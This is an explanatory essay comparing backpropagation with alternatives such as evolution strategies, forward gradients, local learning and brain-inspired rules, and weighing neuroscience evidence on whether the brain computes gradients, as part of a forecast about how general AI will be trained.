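Backpropagation needs every operation in a program to have a derivative. The function max(0, z) has none at exactly zero, so software picks a value there. In principle, this can give a wrong answer. The function |t| − |t| is always zero, so its slope is zero, but picking a slope for each term separately at t = 0 can give 2. In practice this seldom matters, and Gasnikov and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on random samples of data still converges with the values software returns.

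The problem is bigger when the loss comes from a physical measurement or somebody else's simulator, because backpropagation then has no series of known operations to go back through. The same is true of some hardware. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (Qin and Huang, 2026) describes optical and analog chips that run the forward pass with very little energy but can't easily run a backward one. Measuring the effect of small changes may be the only practical way to train the physical part of such a system.

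If the network is ordinary software and only the scoring can't be differentiated, reinforcement learning can still use backpropagation for the network, with the score as a multiplier. A smooth substitute for the score often works better. Malladi and colleagues found that a smooth loss helped even with a zeroth-order method, which never computes a derivative. They used the method to train RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to sort questions by type. It reached 68.6% when trained directly on accuracy, which has no useful derivative, and 94.3% when trained on the usual smooth loss.

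Some smooth problems have gradients that carry almost no information about the answer. Computing those gradients cheaply doesn't help.

### Noise over long chains of action

In reinforcement learning, backpropagation computes an exact gradient for the probability of each action, but it doesn't identify which actions raised the score. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and each independently adds one point to the final score or subtracts one. One action's effect is a single point, while the other 9,999 typically contribute about 100 points of noise. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise only by the square root of the number of attempts, so it takes about 10,000 attempts for the noise to shrink to the size of one action's effect.

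This is a serious objection for systems that have to work on a project for weeks, because each attempt takes so much time and compute. Learning can be slow even if the backward pass adds almost no compute. Evolution strategies avoid part of the problem by changing the weights once per attempt and keeping them fixed throughout, so their noise doesn't grow with the number of actions in the same way. It grows instead with the number of dimensions in which the weights can vary. If a task is long enough and its effective dimension is small enough, evolution strategies could learn faster. Developers can also score intermediate steps, which reduces the number of actions each score has to cover with either method.

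### Memory and waiting

Backpropagation has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Qin and Huang describe a 32-layer transformer that processes eight texts of 4,096 tokens at a time, with 4,096 values per token in each layer. At about 16 bytes for each of those values, storing them takes up 69 of the 80 gigabytes on a chip. Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning with Adam took up to 12 times as much memory as running the same model, though this includes the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. An 80-gigabyte chip could run a model with 30 billion weights but fine-tune only one with 2.7 billion.

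The usual remedy, called checkpointing, is to keep a few of the values and recompute the rest during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per weight per token to the original 6, or about a third more computation.

Layers also have to wait for each other. The first layer can't change its weights until the signal has gone through every later layer and come back. If four machines each hold a quarter of the layers and process one batch of data, each machine is idle three quarters of the time. Engineers reduce this by cutting the batch into pieces, so that one machine can start on the second piece while the next machine handles the first. With 32 pieces, each machine works in 32 of the 35 time slots in each pass, so it is idle about 9% of the time. But the machines still need fast connections, which makes it hard to train one large network across computers scattered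 around the world.

These overheads give researchers good reasons to look for alternatives. But they are factors of perhaps 1.3 or 12, while the penalty for using random directions is a factor of millions or billions unless the effective dimension is small. The overheads are most likely to determine the choice of method in fine-tuning, on small devices, or on unusual hardware.

### The bottleneck at the output layer

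A recent finding seems to show that backpropagation loses most of its signal at a language model's last layer. This layer turns a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, the hidden state, into one score for each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The backward pass has to compress the loss's gradient with respect to those 50,000 scores into 4,096 numbers before it reaches the rest of the network. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that the layer suppresses 95–99% of the gradient's norm, or length, in five families of language models.

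The figure sounds worse than it is, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to the original length. If the lost part is 95% as long as the original, the surviving part is about 31% as long, and if the lost part is 99% as long, the surviving part is about 14%. This agrees with the cosine similarities that Godey and Artzi report, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. These can't be compared with the similarity of 0.1 that ten million random directions achieved, because the random estimate is a poor guide to the gradient of the weights, while backpropagation still computes that gradient exactly at the output layer. The lost part is the part of the desired change in scores that no change to the hidden state could produce.

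The bottleneck does slow learning. Godey and Artzi trained eight models, each with about 2 billion weights and the same transformer inside, and varied only the width of the passage to the output, from 32 to 4,096. The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss 16 times as fast. They also invented a trivial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this rule perfectly, but when the language had 131,072 symbols, theirs failed to learn it at any step size they tried.

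This is a fault in the output layer more than in backpropagation. Any method that trains the same layer in small steps, including evolution strategies, can move the scores only in the directions the layer allows. Godey and Artzi call for new output layers, but they show that the more elaborate ones others have proposed don't automatically remove the bottleneck. If somebody finds a better design, networks trained by backpropagation will probably learn faster.

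### How far the argument reaches

The efficiency argument for backpropagation is strongest when a system learns most of what it knows from scratch, in a large component whose output changes smoothly with its weights. Training that component from scores alone, without the backward pass, would be less efficient, and the gap would grow with the number of dimensions that matter. For fine-tuning, that number may be small enough for the gap to be acceptable.

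Local learning avoids this penalty because it can compute an exact gradient within each block of a network. But improving each block on its own training signal isn't guaranteed to improve the whole system, and only experiments can show how much this hurts performance.

The efficiency of backpropagation also doesn't show that general AI must have a large differentiable part. A learner that searches for short symbolic programs can't improve them in small steps, because changing one instruction can change everything a program does. The computation it needs depends on how many bad programs it can rule out without running them, and efficient gradients don't help with that. To conclude that general AI will contain neural networks trained by backpropagation, we also have to assume that the first general AI will need to store much of its skill in adjustable numbers.

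## Can large networks be trained without backpropagation?

Researchers have fine-tuned language models with tens of billions of weights without a backward pass, but those models had already gained most of their abilities through backpropagation. Networks trained from random weights without any backpropagation are much smaller, usually with a few million weights or fewer. Researchers have trained a network with 2 billion weights from scratch using a compromise that splits the network into blocks and runs a separate, shorter backward pass inside each.

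### Fine-tuning with evolution strategies

Evolution strategies need only a network that runs forwards and a way to score what it produces. Qiu, Gan and colleagues, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tune a language model by repeating four steps:

1. Make about 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Run every copy on the task and score its answers.
3. Rescale the scores so that good copies count for more than bad ones.
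4. Add up the noise patterns, each multiplied by its copy's score, and move the original weights a small step in that direction.

A program can test the copies one at a time. It generates a noise pattern from a random seed, adds it to the weights, runs the model, subtracts the noise, and keeps only the seed and the score. Training then takes about as much memory as running the model.

Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The method did well across several model families and sizes with the same settings, whereas they tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run. It was also competitive with strong reinforcement-learning systems on standard maths benchmarks.

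*Evolution Strategies at Scale* claims the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of a billion-weight language model. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an evolution strategy, because Malladi and colleagues had already fine-tuned models with up to 66 billion weights using one random direction per step. The paper used 30 samples per step, which is very few for a space with a billion dimensions. Its success fits the idea that a pretrained model needs changes in only a few effective dimensions, and it gives no reason to think that 30 samples would be enough to train a model from scratch.

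### EGGROLL's cheaper noise

Larger populations are limited by how fast the processor can fetch data from memory. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary evolution strategies need a random number for each weight in every copy of the layer. The processor has to fetch all these numbers from memory and may use each one only once. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, calculate that an Nvidia H100 chip has to do around 300 operations per byte fetched to use its full computing capacity, but here it does less than one.

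Their method, EGGROLL, builds each table of noise from two lists of 4,096 random numbers, a and b. The noise on the weight from input j to output i is aᵢ × bⱼ. This takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the layer's output becomes

W x + σ (b · x) a

where W is the original table of weights, x is the input and σ sets the size of the noise. The first term uses the same W for every copy, so the processor can handle all the copies together. The second term takes only one dot product and one multiplication of a list by a number. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of a plain model answering a batch of questions, and for large networks and populations it is over a hundred times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies.

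Every row of a table built this way is a multiple of the same list b, so the table has rank one. The sum of many such tables can have a higher rank, and with at least 4,096 copies the final update can have full rank.

Sarkar and colleagues did most of their fine-tuning on RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. It needs little memory per response, which leaves room for more copies and so favours their method, EGGROLL. With the same hardware and time, a version with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question.

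Fine-tuning with EGGROLL also raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a transformer with about 4 billion weights, from 28.0% to 41.4% on five maths benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reached the same average, though its figures come from another group's work. EGGROLL scored higher than reinforcement learning on MATH-500 (75.8% against 67.4%) and lower on MinervaMath (31.3% against 40.1%).

The largest model was a version of RWKV-7 with 14 billion weights. After 12 hours of training on 32 graphics processors, its score rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 competition. GRPO was not tested at this size because its Adam optimizer needed too much memory.

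The method is still improving. EGGROLL normally tests each noise pattern twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted, and uses the difference in score. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) tests each pattern once and compares its score with the other copies' average, which allows twice as many patterns for the same computation. In equal time, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 2.9 points for a model with 1.7 billion weights, 14.1 points at 8 billion and 7.9 points at 14 billion.

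### A language model evolved from scratch

A smaller experiment matters more for forecasts about backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues trained a recurrent network from random weights to predict text one character at a time. It has six layers of 256 units and, by their formula, about 4.9 million weights. Every weight is a whole number from −127 to 127. The network has no activation functions such as max(0, z) because the hardware supplies the nonlinearity by clipping any sum outside this range.

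The training program scores each noise pattern +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the network does better with the pattern added or subtracted. It then adds up the scored patterns and moves each weight whose total exceeds a threshold by one whole step. With a population of 1,048,576, the network reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, better than the 3.58 reached by a transformer trained by backpropagation.

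The models in this comparison differed in more than their training method. They had the same number of layers and the same width, and both trained on 16 sequences of text per step. But one was a recurrent network with 8-bit integers, and the other was a transformer with 32-bit floating-point numbers. The transformer was also trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, although developers normally use Adam or a newer optimizer, which usually works much better for transformers. A fair test would at least tune the baseline the way a company would.

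The largest population took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline, and so around 180 times the energy if the processors drew similar power. That much computation could have trained a much larger transformer. Sarkar and colleagues present the result as a way to turn extra computation into better predictions when data is scarce, which is a more modest claim than matching backpropagation with equal computation. Both models also predicted poorly. A loss of 3.40 bits per byte means giving the correct next character a typical probability of about 9%, compared with 8% for the transformer.

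The experiment is still an advance, because a population of only 2 did much worse on the same data, and nobody could have run a million copies on one graphics processor without a technique like EGGROLL's. Evolution strategies can also train networks that backpropagation handles badly, such as recurrent networks that read very long texts, or systems that pass information through ordinary programs. If one of those designs turned out to be much more capable than a transformer, developers might replace backpropagation with evolution strategies to train it, even though they are less efficient.

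### When the evolved update approaches the gradient

Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, EGGROLL's average update approaches the gradient as the number of weights grows. The argument starts with ordinary random noise. Let v be a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let g be the gradient of the score. If the noise σv is small, the score changes by about σ(g · v). Multiplying this change by v, dividing by σ and averaging over all possible v gives

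average of v × (g · v) = g

because the contributions from different weights cancel out, and each weight's own contribution averages to its entry in g.

This works only while the score is nearly linear over the distance the noise covers, which is about σ√d. As the network grows, that distance shrinks only if σ falls faster than 1/√d. If σ falls at exactly that rate, errors from the third derivative can remain however large the network gets, and if it falls more slowly, the update grows without limit for some smooth functions. EGGROLL's rank-one noise needs stronger conditions, including a limit on how fast the score's curvature changes. Sarkar and colleagues argue that very wide networks meet these conditions under standard theoretical assumptions.

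The theorem doesn't explain why the integer network succeeded. With whole-number weights and rounding, the score changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Noise provides useful information only when it is large enough to change the score.

Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function for which EGGROLL's average update, at the noise sizes people use in practice, pushes the weights away from a local optimum. For quadratic functions, though, the average update equals the gradient whatever the size of the noise. Their fine-tuning results suggest that EGGROLL works well enough on real language models, but the counterexample rules out a general guarantee.

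Population size is another limit, because the theorem describes an average over infinitely many copies. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies that the error in the update is still about four times as long as the gradient after a million noise patterns. Most of this error comes from the large number of weights. EGGROLL's shortcut of using rank-one noise adds only 0.098% to the variance at that width. A million copies were enough to roughly estimate the right direction for the network with 4.9 million weights, but a network with a billion weights would need more than 100 million noise patterns for an equally good estimate.

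### Forward gradients and one-weight mutations

A forward gradient gets slightly more information from each random direction because the program computes the exact rate at which the loss changes along that direction while the network runs forwards, instead of estimating it from separate runs. Qin and Huang reduce the noise by calculating the output layer's gradient separately, using a simple formula that requires no backward pass through the rest of the network. This layer holds 80% of the 16 million weights in their language model, so only the other 20% need random directions.

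They report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is undecided:

| How the language model learned | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 150 |
| Exact output layer, random directions elsewhere with very small steps | 387 |
| Exact output layer, everything else left random | 668 |
| Exact output layer, random directions elsewhere with normal steps | 1,733 |
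| Random directions for all weights | 2,885 |

At the normal step size, training the inner layers gave worse results than leaving them random. Qin and Huang attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which took full-sized steps along directions that were mostly noise. Cutting the step size to 3% of normal fixed the problem. The best version used 35% less memory than backpropagation, but each training step took 3.2 times as long. The gap in quality between the two methods grew when more of the network depended on random directions.

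*Beyond Backpropagation* (Zhao, 2026) uses an even simpler method, which slightly changes one randomly chosen weight at a time and keeps the change unless the loss rises. To save time, the program stores the results of the layers before that weight, since the change doesn't affect them. A five-layer network with about 335,000 weights learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images, with 98.30% accuracy. The same network trained by backpropagation reached about 98.19%. Zhao's method took 2.5 hours, while backpropagation took 23 minutes, even though it had to process all 60,000 training images before every update, which isn't how people normally use it.

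Most individual weights mattered very little. In a 21-layer network, weights averaged fewer than 0.5 successful changes each, so at least half still had their random starting values at the end. Zhao even trained a network solely by deleting weights. This is evidence that digit recognition is easy for a large network, and it makes the result harder to extend to tasks that require a network to store a lot of knowledge.

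Zhao also trained a three-layer transformer, with roughly 160,000 weights judging by its dimensions, to predict the text of Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. After 48 hours it predicted 47% of the characters in unseen text correctly and wrote lines such as "What with my reather, reads". It had learned many common words and the layout of a play, including speakers' names and line breaks. There is no backpropagation baseline for this model, but Zhao says the method's core limitation is that it is considerably slower than backpropagation for transformers.

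### Local learning at 2 billion weights

The best results for networks trained from scratch come from local learning. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a 24-layer transformer into two or four blocks. Each block passes its output forwards, but no gradient passes back between blocks. Instead, each early block has a small network attached, called a head, that predicts the next token from the block's output. The error in this prediction trains the block. The heads can be removed after training.

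Earlier versions of local learning gave every head its own output layer, so early blocks had no information about how later blocks represent words. SOLO instead gives all the heads a read-only copy of the final output layer from the previous training step, so no block has to wait for the current step to finish. In a test model with 40 million weights, sharing the output layer raised the cosine similarity between the local gradients and those from full backpropagation from 0.52 to 0.70.

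All the main models trained on 15 billion tokens. Their perplexities on text from Wikipedia were:

| Weights | Backpropagation | SOLO, two blocks | SOLO, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 (3.6% higher) | 31.19 (11.2% higher) |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 (3.1% higher) | 23.59 (9.2% higher) |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 (3.1% higher) | 22.21 (6.1% higher) |

Without task-specific training, the models with 2 billion weights averaged 46.1% accuracy on six tests of reading and common sense when trained by backpropagation, 45.8% with two blocks and 45.3% with four. Yin and colleagues emphasise that the gap narrows as models grow. It clearly does with four blocks, but with two it hardly changed between 1.3 and 2 billion weights. The larger models were also trained on fewer tokens per weight, which may explain some of the narrowing. Within each run, the gap appeared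 in the first 2 billion tokens and then stayed about the same.

The comparison uses equal data for both methods but not equal computation. With two blocks, the heads add 11–13% to the computation. Splitting the smallest model into eight blocks would have added 89%, so Yin and colleagues did not try it.

In return, the blocks release their stored values early. At 2 billion weights with four blocks, memory per processor fell from 48.0 to 26.7 gigabytes, though training processed a quarter fewer tokens per second. The method does better when each processor holds a different part of the network. On a 96-layer model spread over eight processors, the freed memory allowed larger batches, and training ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best ordinary pipeline training in the comparison. When Yin and colleagues limited the link between two processors to one gigabit per second, backpropagation lost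 51% of its speed, while SOLO lost only 1.2%.

These practical advantages could lead developers to adopt something like SOLO for training across distant data centres. But each block contains 6 or 12 transformer layers, and ordinary backpropagation runs through all of them and the head. Local learning shortens the backward pass but still uses backpropagation, so a general AI trained this way would still consist of gradient-trained networks.

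### Brain-like and physical learning rules

Feedback alignment keeps the backward pass but multiplies the error by fixed random numbers instead of the forward weights. In the two-weight network from the first section, backpropagation carried the error of −2 back to the hidden unit by multiplying it by w₂, which was 2. If feedback alignment uses 0.7 in place of w₂, the entry for w₁ becomes −1.4 instead of −4, which is too small but has the right sign. If it uses −0.7, w₁ starts out moving the wrong way. The method can work because the forward weights tend to change until they roughly agree with the random ones.

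In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity in a neighbouring layer. During training, the program fixes the input and the correct output, then repeatedly adjusts the activity of the hidden units until the prediction errors between layers are as small as possible. It changes the weights only after this, and the change to each weight depends on the activity and error at the two ends of its connection.

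Equilibrium propagation treats the network as a physical system that settles into a state of low energy, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The network settles once with only the input fixed. Then a weak force pulls the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. The method adjusts each weight based on how the activity of the two units it connects differs between the two states. If the force is weak enough, these differences give the gradient, so the method does roughly what backpropagation does without a separate backward pass.

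Qin and Huang report that both methods match backpropagation on shallow networks, but the repeated settling multiplies the computation needed for each training step. This would matter less in a machine that settles by itself.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the authors of the 1986 backpropagation paper, proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data. For digit recognition, the true data might be an image of a 7 with the label "7" written into its corner, and the false data the same image with the label "4". Each layer has a score called goodness, the sum of the squares of its units' outputs. The layer learns to make its goodness high for true data and low for false data:

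probability that the data is true = s(goodness − threshold)

where s is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. To classify a new image, the network can try each label in turn and choose the one with the highest goodness. Every layer adjusts its own weights, and no error passes from one layer to another.

*Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward–Forward Learning* (Beigzad and Verma, 2026) tried to improve the method by measuring goodness in several ways and choosing harder false examples as training progressed. According to its introduction, accuracy rose from 92% to 94.45% on MNIST and from 81% to 84.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The abstract gives smaller gains of 1.45 and 1.5 points. The new version also used a deeper network than the baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the changes to the method. Hinton's original paper reported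 an error rate of only about 1.4% on MNIST, so the algorithm can do much better than this 92% baseline.

The larger problem is that much of this research still uses MNIST. In 2018, Bartunov and co-authors tested feedback alignment and a related method, target propagation, on harder images. Many versions did well on MNIST but far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of photographs. According to Yin and colleagues, forward-only rules such as forward-forward have still not reached language-model pretraining. This doesn't prove that these methods can't scale, since they have had much less money and engineering than backpropagation. But to train general AI, one of them would need a much bigger jump in scale than evolution strategies or local learning would.

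### Training in analogue hardware

These rules may be most useful in practice for hardware that computes with light or electrical currents. Qin and Huang describe three ways to train such a device. The first is to build an accurate simulation of it, run backpropagation on the simulation and copy the weights across. The second, for optical devices, is to send light through in reverse and measure it along the way, so the device itself performs the backward pass. The third is to use a method like evolution strategies, which involves changing the device slightly and measuring the result.

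The first two still depend on backpropagation or a physical version of it, so energy-efficient analogue chips wouldn't necessarily end its use. The third would end it if the network learned everything on the chip, but the number of measurements would grow with the number of weights, which could cancel out the energy saved on each measurement. Qin and Huang developed their method with such chips in mind but tested it on ordinary graphics processors, so their results can't show whether the chips would save energy overall.

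### How the methods compare

The last column of this table assumes that the first general AI learned everything by the method in that row. Where the component claim would be false, the only reason is that it specifies backpropagation, since the system would still be a neural network. Local learning has come closest to matching backpropagation in training large models from scratch, and the component claim allows it.

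| Method | Largest model tested | Comparison with backpropagation | Component claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGGROLL after ordinary pretraining (Sarkar and colleagues) | 14 billion weights | Same average as reinforcement learning at 4 billion weights; no comparison at 14 billion | True, because pretraining used backpropagation |
| EGGROLL from random weights (Sarkar and colleagues) | 4.9 million weights | 3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte, with a weak baseline and 180 times the GPU-hours | False |
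| Forward gradients (Qin and Huang) | Language model with 16 million weights | Perplexity of 387 against 150 | False |
| One-weight mutations (Zhao) | Transformer with about 160,000 weights; larger digit classifiers | Level on digits but slower; no comparison for the language model | False |
| Local learning (Yin and colleagues) | 2 billion weights | Perplexity 3.1% higher with two blocks, 6.1% with four | True |
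| Feedback alignment | ImageNet classifiers in the 2018 tests | Close on digits, far behind on ImageNet | False |
| Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation | Mostly shallow networks | Similar accuracy there, with more computation per step | False |
| Forward-forward | Small image classifiers | Close on digits at best; no language-model pretraining | False |
| Analogue hardware | No large model | No direct comparison | True if the weights come from backpropagation on a simulation, false if they come from measured changes alone |

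## Does the brain count for or against the prediction?

The brain is a network of neurons that changes its connections with experience, and it can do most intellectual work because it is what people do it with. To get from this fact to the component claim takes three steps:

1. Some neural network is generally intelligent, so an artificial one could be.
2. Backpropagation could find the weights for such a network.
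3. The first general AI will contain a network trained that way.

The first step is fairly safe. Real neurons are more complicated than artificial units, but a large enough group of artificial units can approximate a real neuron. A supporter of symbolic AI could still object that neurons may only be the hardware on which the brain runs something like rules, which engineers could write directly.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because good weights can exist without gradient descent ever reaching them. In the two-weight network from the first section, training that started with w₁ at −0.5 never changed the weights, although weights that solved the problem were close by. The brain would be much stronger evidence for this step if it learned by backpropagation. It has little bearing on the third step, which is about which design comes first.

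### Why the brain probably doesn't run textbook backpropagation

In the two-weight network, the backward pass multiplied the error by the forward weight w₂, which was 2. A computer can read w₂ from memory, but a synapse passes signals in only one direction. A brain would need a second connection running back from the output neuron, also with a strength of 2. When learning raised the forward connection to 2.1, the backward one would have to rise to 2.1 too. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the circuitry of the cortex doesn't support this kind of mirroring.

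According to *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 forum post, this problem led Geoffrey Hinton to give up for a decade on the idea that the brain uses backpropagation. He returned to it after DeepMind researchers showed in 2016 that a network could also be trained with fixed random backward weights, a method called feedback alignment. The backward weights therefore don't have to mirror the forward weights exactly, though feedback alignment did badly on harder images.

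Textbook backpropagation also runs its forward and backward passes separately. A brain keeps seeing and hearing while it learns, so to use backpropagation, each neuron would need some way to signal both what it has detected and how it should change.

Learning from sequences is even harder for a brain to do by backpropagation. When a recurrent network reads a sentence and makes a mistake at the end, backpropagation works from the last word back to the first, using a stored copy of the network's state at each word. To do the same, a brain would have to replay the activity of all its neurons in reverse. A more plausible mechanism is for each synapse to keep a fading chemical trace of its recent activity, which a later signal, such as a reward, turns into a lasting change. But the trace doesn't record how that activity affected later events through other neurons, so it would be a less accurate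 guide than the gradient.

Two older objections are weaker: neurons send brief pulses, not numbers, and nobody gives the brain a correct answer for everything it sees. *Brains and backprop* summarises Hinton's replies that the average rate of random pulses can convey a number, and that a network can generate its own errors by predicting parts of its input. Language models now learn most of what they know through this kind of prediction.

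### How the brain might approximate a gradient

Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues argue in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020) that feedback connections don't have to carry an explicit error signal. Feedback can instead change neurons' activity, and the size of the change can represent the error. In the two-weight network, the hidden unit's activity was 0.5, and raising it would have lowered the loss. If feedback from the output raised the activity to 0.7, the incoming connection would strengthen in response to the increase of 0.2. A synapse could detect this change locally. But to match the gradient, the feedback would have to change each neuron's activity by the right amount, so the backward connections would still need roughly suitable strengths.

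The anatomy of the cortex suggests how a neuron could handle both signals at once. Its main type of neuron, the pyramidal cell, receives sensory input near its cell body and feedback from other areas on distant branches called apical dendrites. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes that feedback to these branches controls how bursts of pulses change the synapses. Simulated networks that learn this way can recognise complex images.

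*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such signals in six mice. In each mouse, the researchers chose two groups of four or five neurons. The difference in activity between the groups rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. Because the researchers had invented this rule, they knew whether more activity in a given neuron would raise or lower the error, which nobody knows in ordinary learning.

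In all six mice, the distant branches received different signals depending on the neuron's role. While the error was falling, the branches were more active than expected from the cell body's activity in the first group of neurons, and less active in the second. While the error was rising, the pattern reversed. A gradient also gives each part of a network its own signal, whereas a simple burst of reward chemical sends every neuron the same one. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that suppress the branches, the role-specific signals disappeared and the mice learned poorly.

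The study, which according to MIT appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best direct evidence so far that the brain does something like computing a gradient. But the signals were faint. A classifier that used them to predict whether an attempt would succeed was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The signals also followed the error's rate of change, unlike the error signals in classical backpropagation. And because the recorded neurons controlled the pattern directly, the experiment couldn't test the difficult part, which is whether errors travel back through several layers of neurons.

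If the brain used backpropagation, activity should travel up through the visual areas and errors should then travel back down. Raugel and colleagues tested this by comparing the gradients of eight image networks with two sets of brain recordings, one from eight people who each viewed 10,000 scenes and one from four people who viewed 22,500 images. The gradients helped predict brain activity, even after accounting for the networks' ordinary activity. But the gradients from all layers matched the brain best at the same moment instead of one after another, and the match between layers and brain areas didn't run in the expected direction either.

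This counts against a literal backward pass, but less strongly against the proposal by Lillicrap and colleagues. The gradients depended on each network's own loss, and the brain may be reducing a different one. The scanners also average over huge numbers of neurons, so they couldn't have detected signals in the branches of single cells.

### Prospective configuration

Other researchers think approximating backpropagation is the wrong goal. Their alternative is prospective configuration, the principle behind predictive coding, in which neural activity settles first and the weights then change to make the new activity permanent. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) explains the advantage with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but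 hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Backpropagation weakens the whole path from the sight of the river to the sound of water. Part of that path also leads to the smell of salmon, so the bear will now expect the smell less too.

A small network shows the effect. The river is an input of 1, which feeds one hidden unit, which feeds one output for sound and one for smell. All three weights start at 1, so both outputs are 1, but the correct answers are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation with a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight to the sound output, both to 0.9. Prospective configuration, in its predictive-coding form, first lets the hidden unit settle at ⅔, a compromise between the input and the two correct answers. At this level, the smell output would be too low, so the method raises the weight to smell while lowering the other two.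 A step size of 0.25 reduces the sound by about the same amount:

| | Sound (target 0) | Smell (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Further steps of backpropagation would repair the damage, but an animal may have to act before they happen.

Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer image classifier. It also did better when the network had few examples, changed its weights after every example, alternated between two tasks, or had to adapt to changes in what some outputs meant. They tuned the step size separately for each method. But the networks were small, and engineers normally average gradients over many examples, which helps backpropagation much more than it helps prospective configuration.

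They also compared prospective configuration and backpropagation with earlier experiments on people and animals. In one, people moved a stick towards a target while something pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, the push from the blue trials came with a red background. This changed how people moved on the next blue trial, as if they had learned something about blue without seeing it. A small network using prospective configuration reproduced the effect because the push activated the hidden unit that represented the blue context. Backpropagation did not change that unit's outgoing weights because the unit was inactive.

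This result counts against backpropagation in a simple network that receives only the current background as input. A network with a memory, trained by backpropagation, might infer the context from recent events and adjust its behaviour without changing any weights, as a language model adapts to its prompt. The comparison also relied on existing data. A more direct test would record neurons and synapses together to check whether neural activity shifts towards its later pattern before the synapses change. Even that might not be decisive, because Lillicrap and colleagues also expect feedback to change activity.

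The two theories differ mainly in how far the activity moves before the weights change. Song and colleagues note that a predictive-coding network makes the same weight changes as backpropagation if its activity changes for only the first few steps, and follows prospective configuration if its activity settles completely. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model circuit with a similar range, in which weak feedback produces learning like backpropagation and strong feedback pulls neurons towards target activities. If the brain uses strong feedback, it is a neural network that learns by a rule other than backpropagation.

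### Would the answer settle the forecast?

*Brains and backprop* argues that learning how the brain learns could settle whether AI needs a major new idea, which the paper calls the "secret sauce". If the brain doesn't use backpropagation and still learns better than our machines, evolution must have found a remarkable algorithm that we lack. If it does use backpropagation, evolution and engineers have found the same solution, and the field is on the right track.

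The author limits this argument to methods that evolution could have reached. Evolution never gave people wheels, but this doesn't show that legs are better, because there may be no series of useful steps that leads to a wheel and a separate axle. This gives four cases:

| Backpropagation in living tissue | Conclusion in *Brains and backprop* |
|---|---|
| Cells can't do it | Unclear |
| Cells could do it, but evolution was unlikely to find it | Unclear |
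| Evolution could have found it, but the brain uses something else | A major idea is probably missing, and human-level AI is far off |
| The brain uses it | Probably no major idea is missing, and human-level AI is closer |

The evidence from mice and people doesn't clearly match any row of the table, because the brain may use a rough substitute for the gradient. Even if we knew how the brain learns, that would tell us less about the prediction than it appears from the table.

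The third row is based on the assumption that evolution would have found the best method available to it. Evolution selects for survival, and the best method for an animal depends on what its brain can do. Neurons are slow and noisy, and a brain can't copy its synapses into another brain. A computer stores weights exactly, and it can copy them to thousands of chips, run different examples on each and add up the gradients. So backpropagation could work better than the brain's method in a data centre, even if it would work worse in an animal.

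The fourth row has a different weakness. A commenter on the post argued that inborn knowledge may matter more than the learning rule. Children seem to hear too few sentences to learn grammar from scratch, so they may be born with much of its structure. Even if they learned the rest by backpropagation, engineers would still have to discover that inborn structure.

Another commenter pointed out that the important question is whether the brain follows a gradient, however it computes one. If it does follow one, but computes it in some awkward biological way, developers can use backpropagation to compute it more directly.

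The "secret sauce" question is about the sufficiency claim. The component claim is in danger only if the missing ingredient is a better learning rule and that rule also works well on computers.

### How much data and energy does each need?

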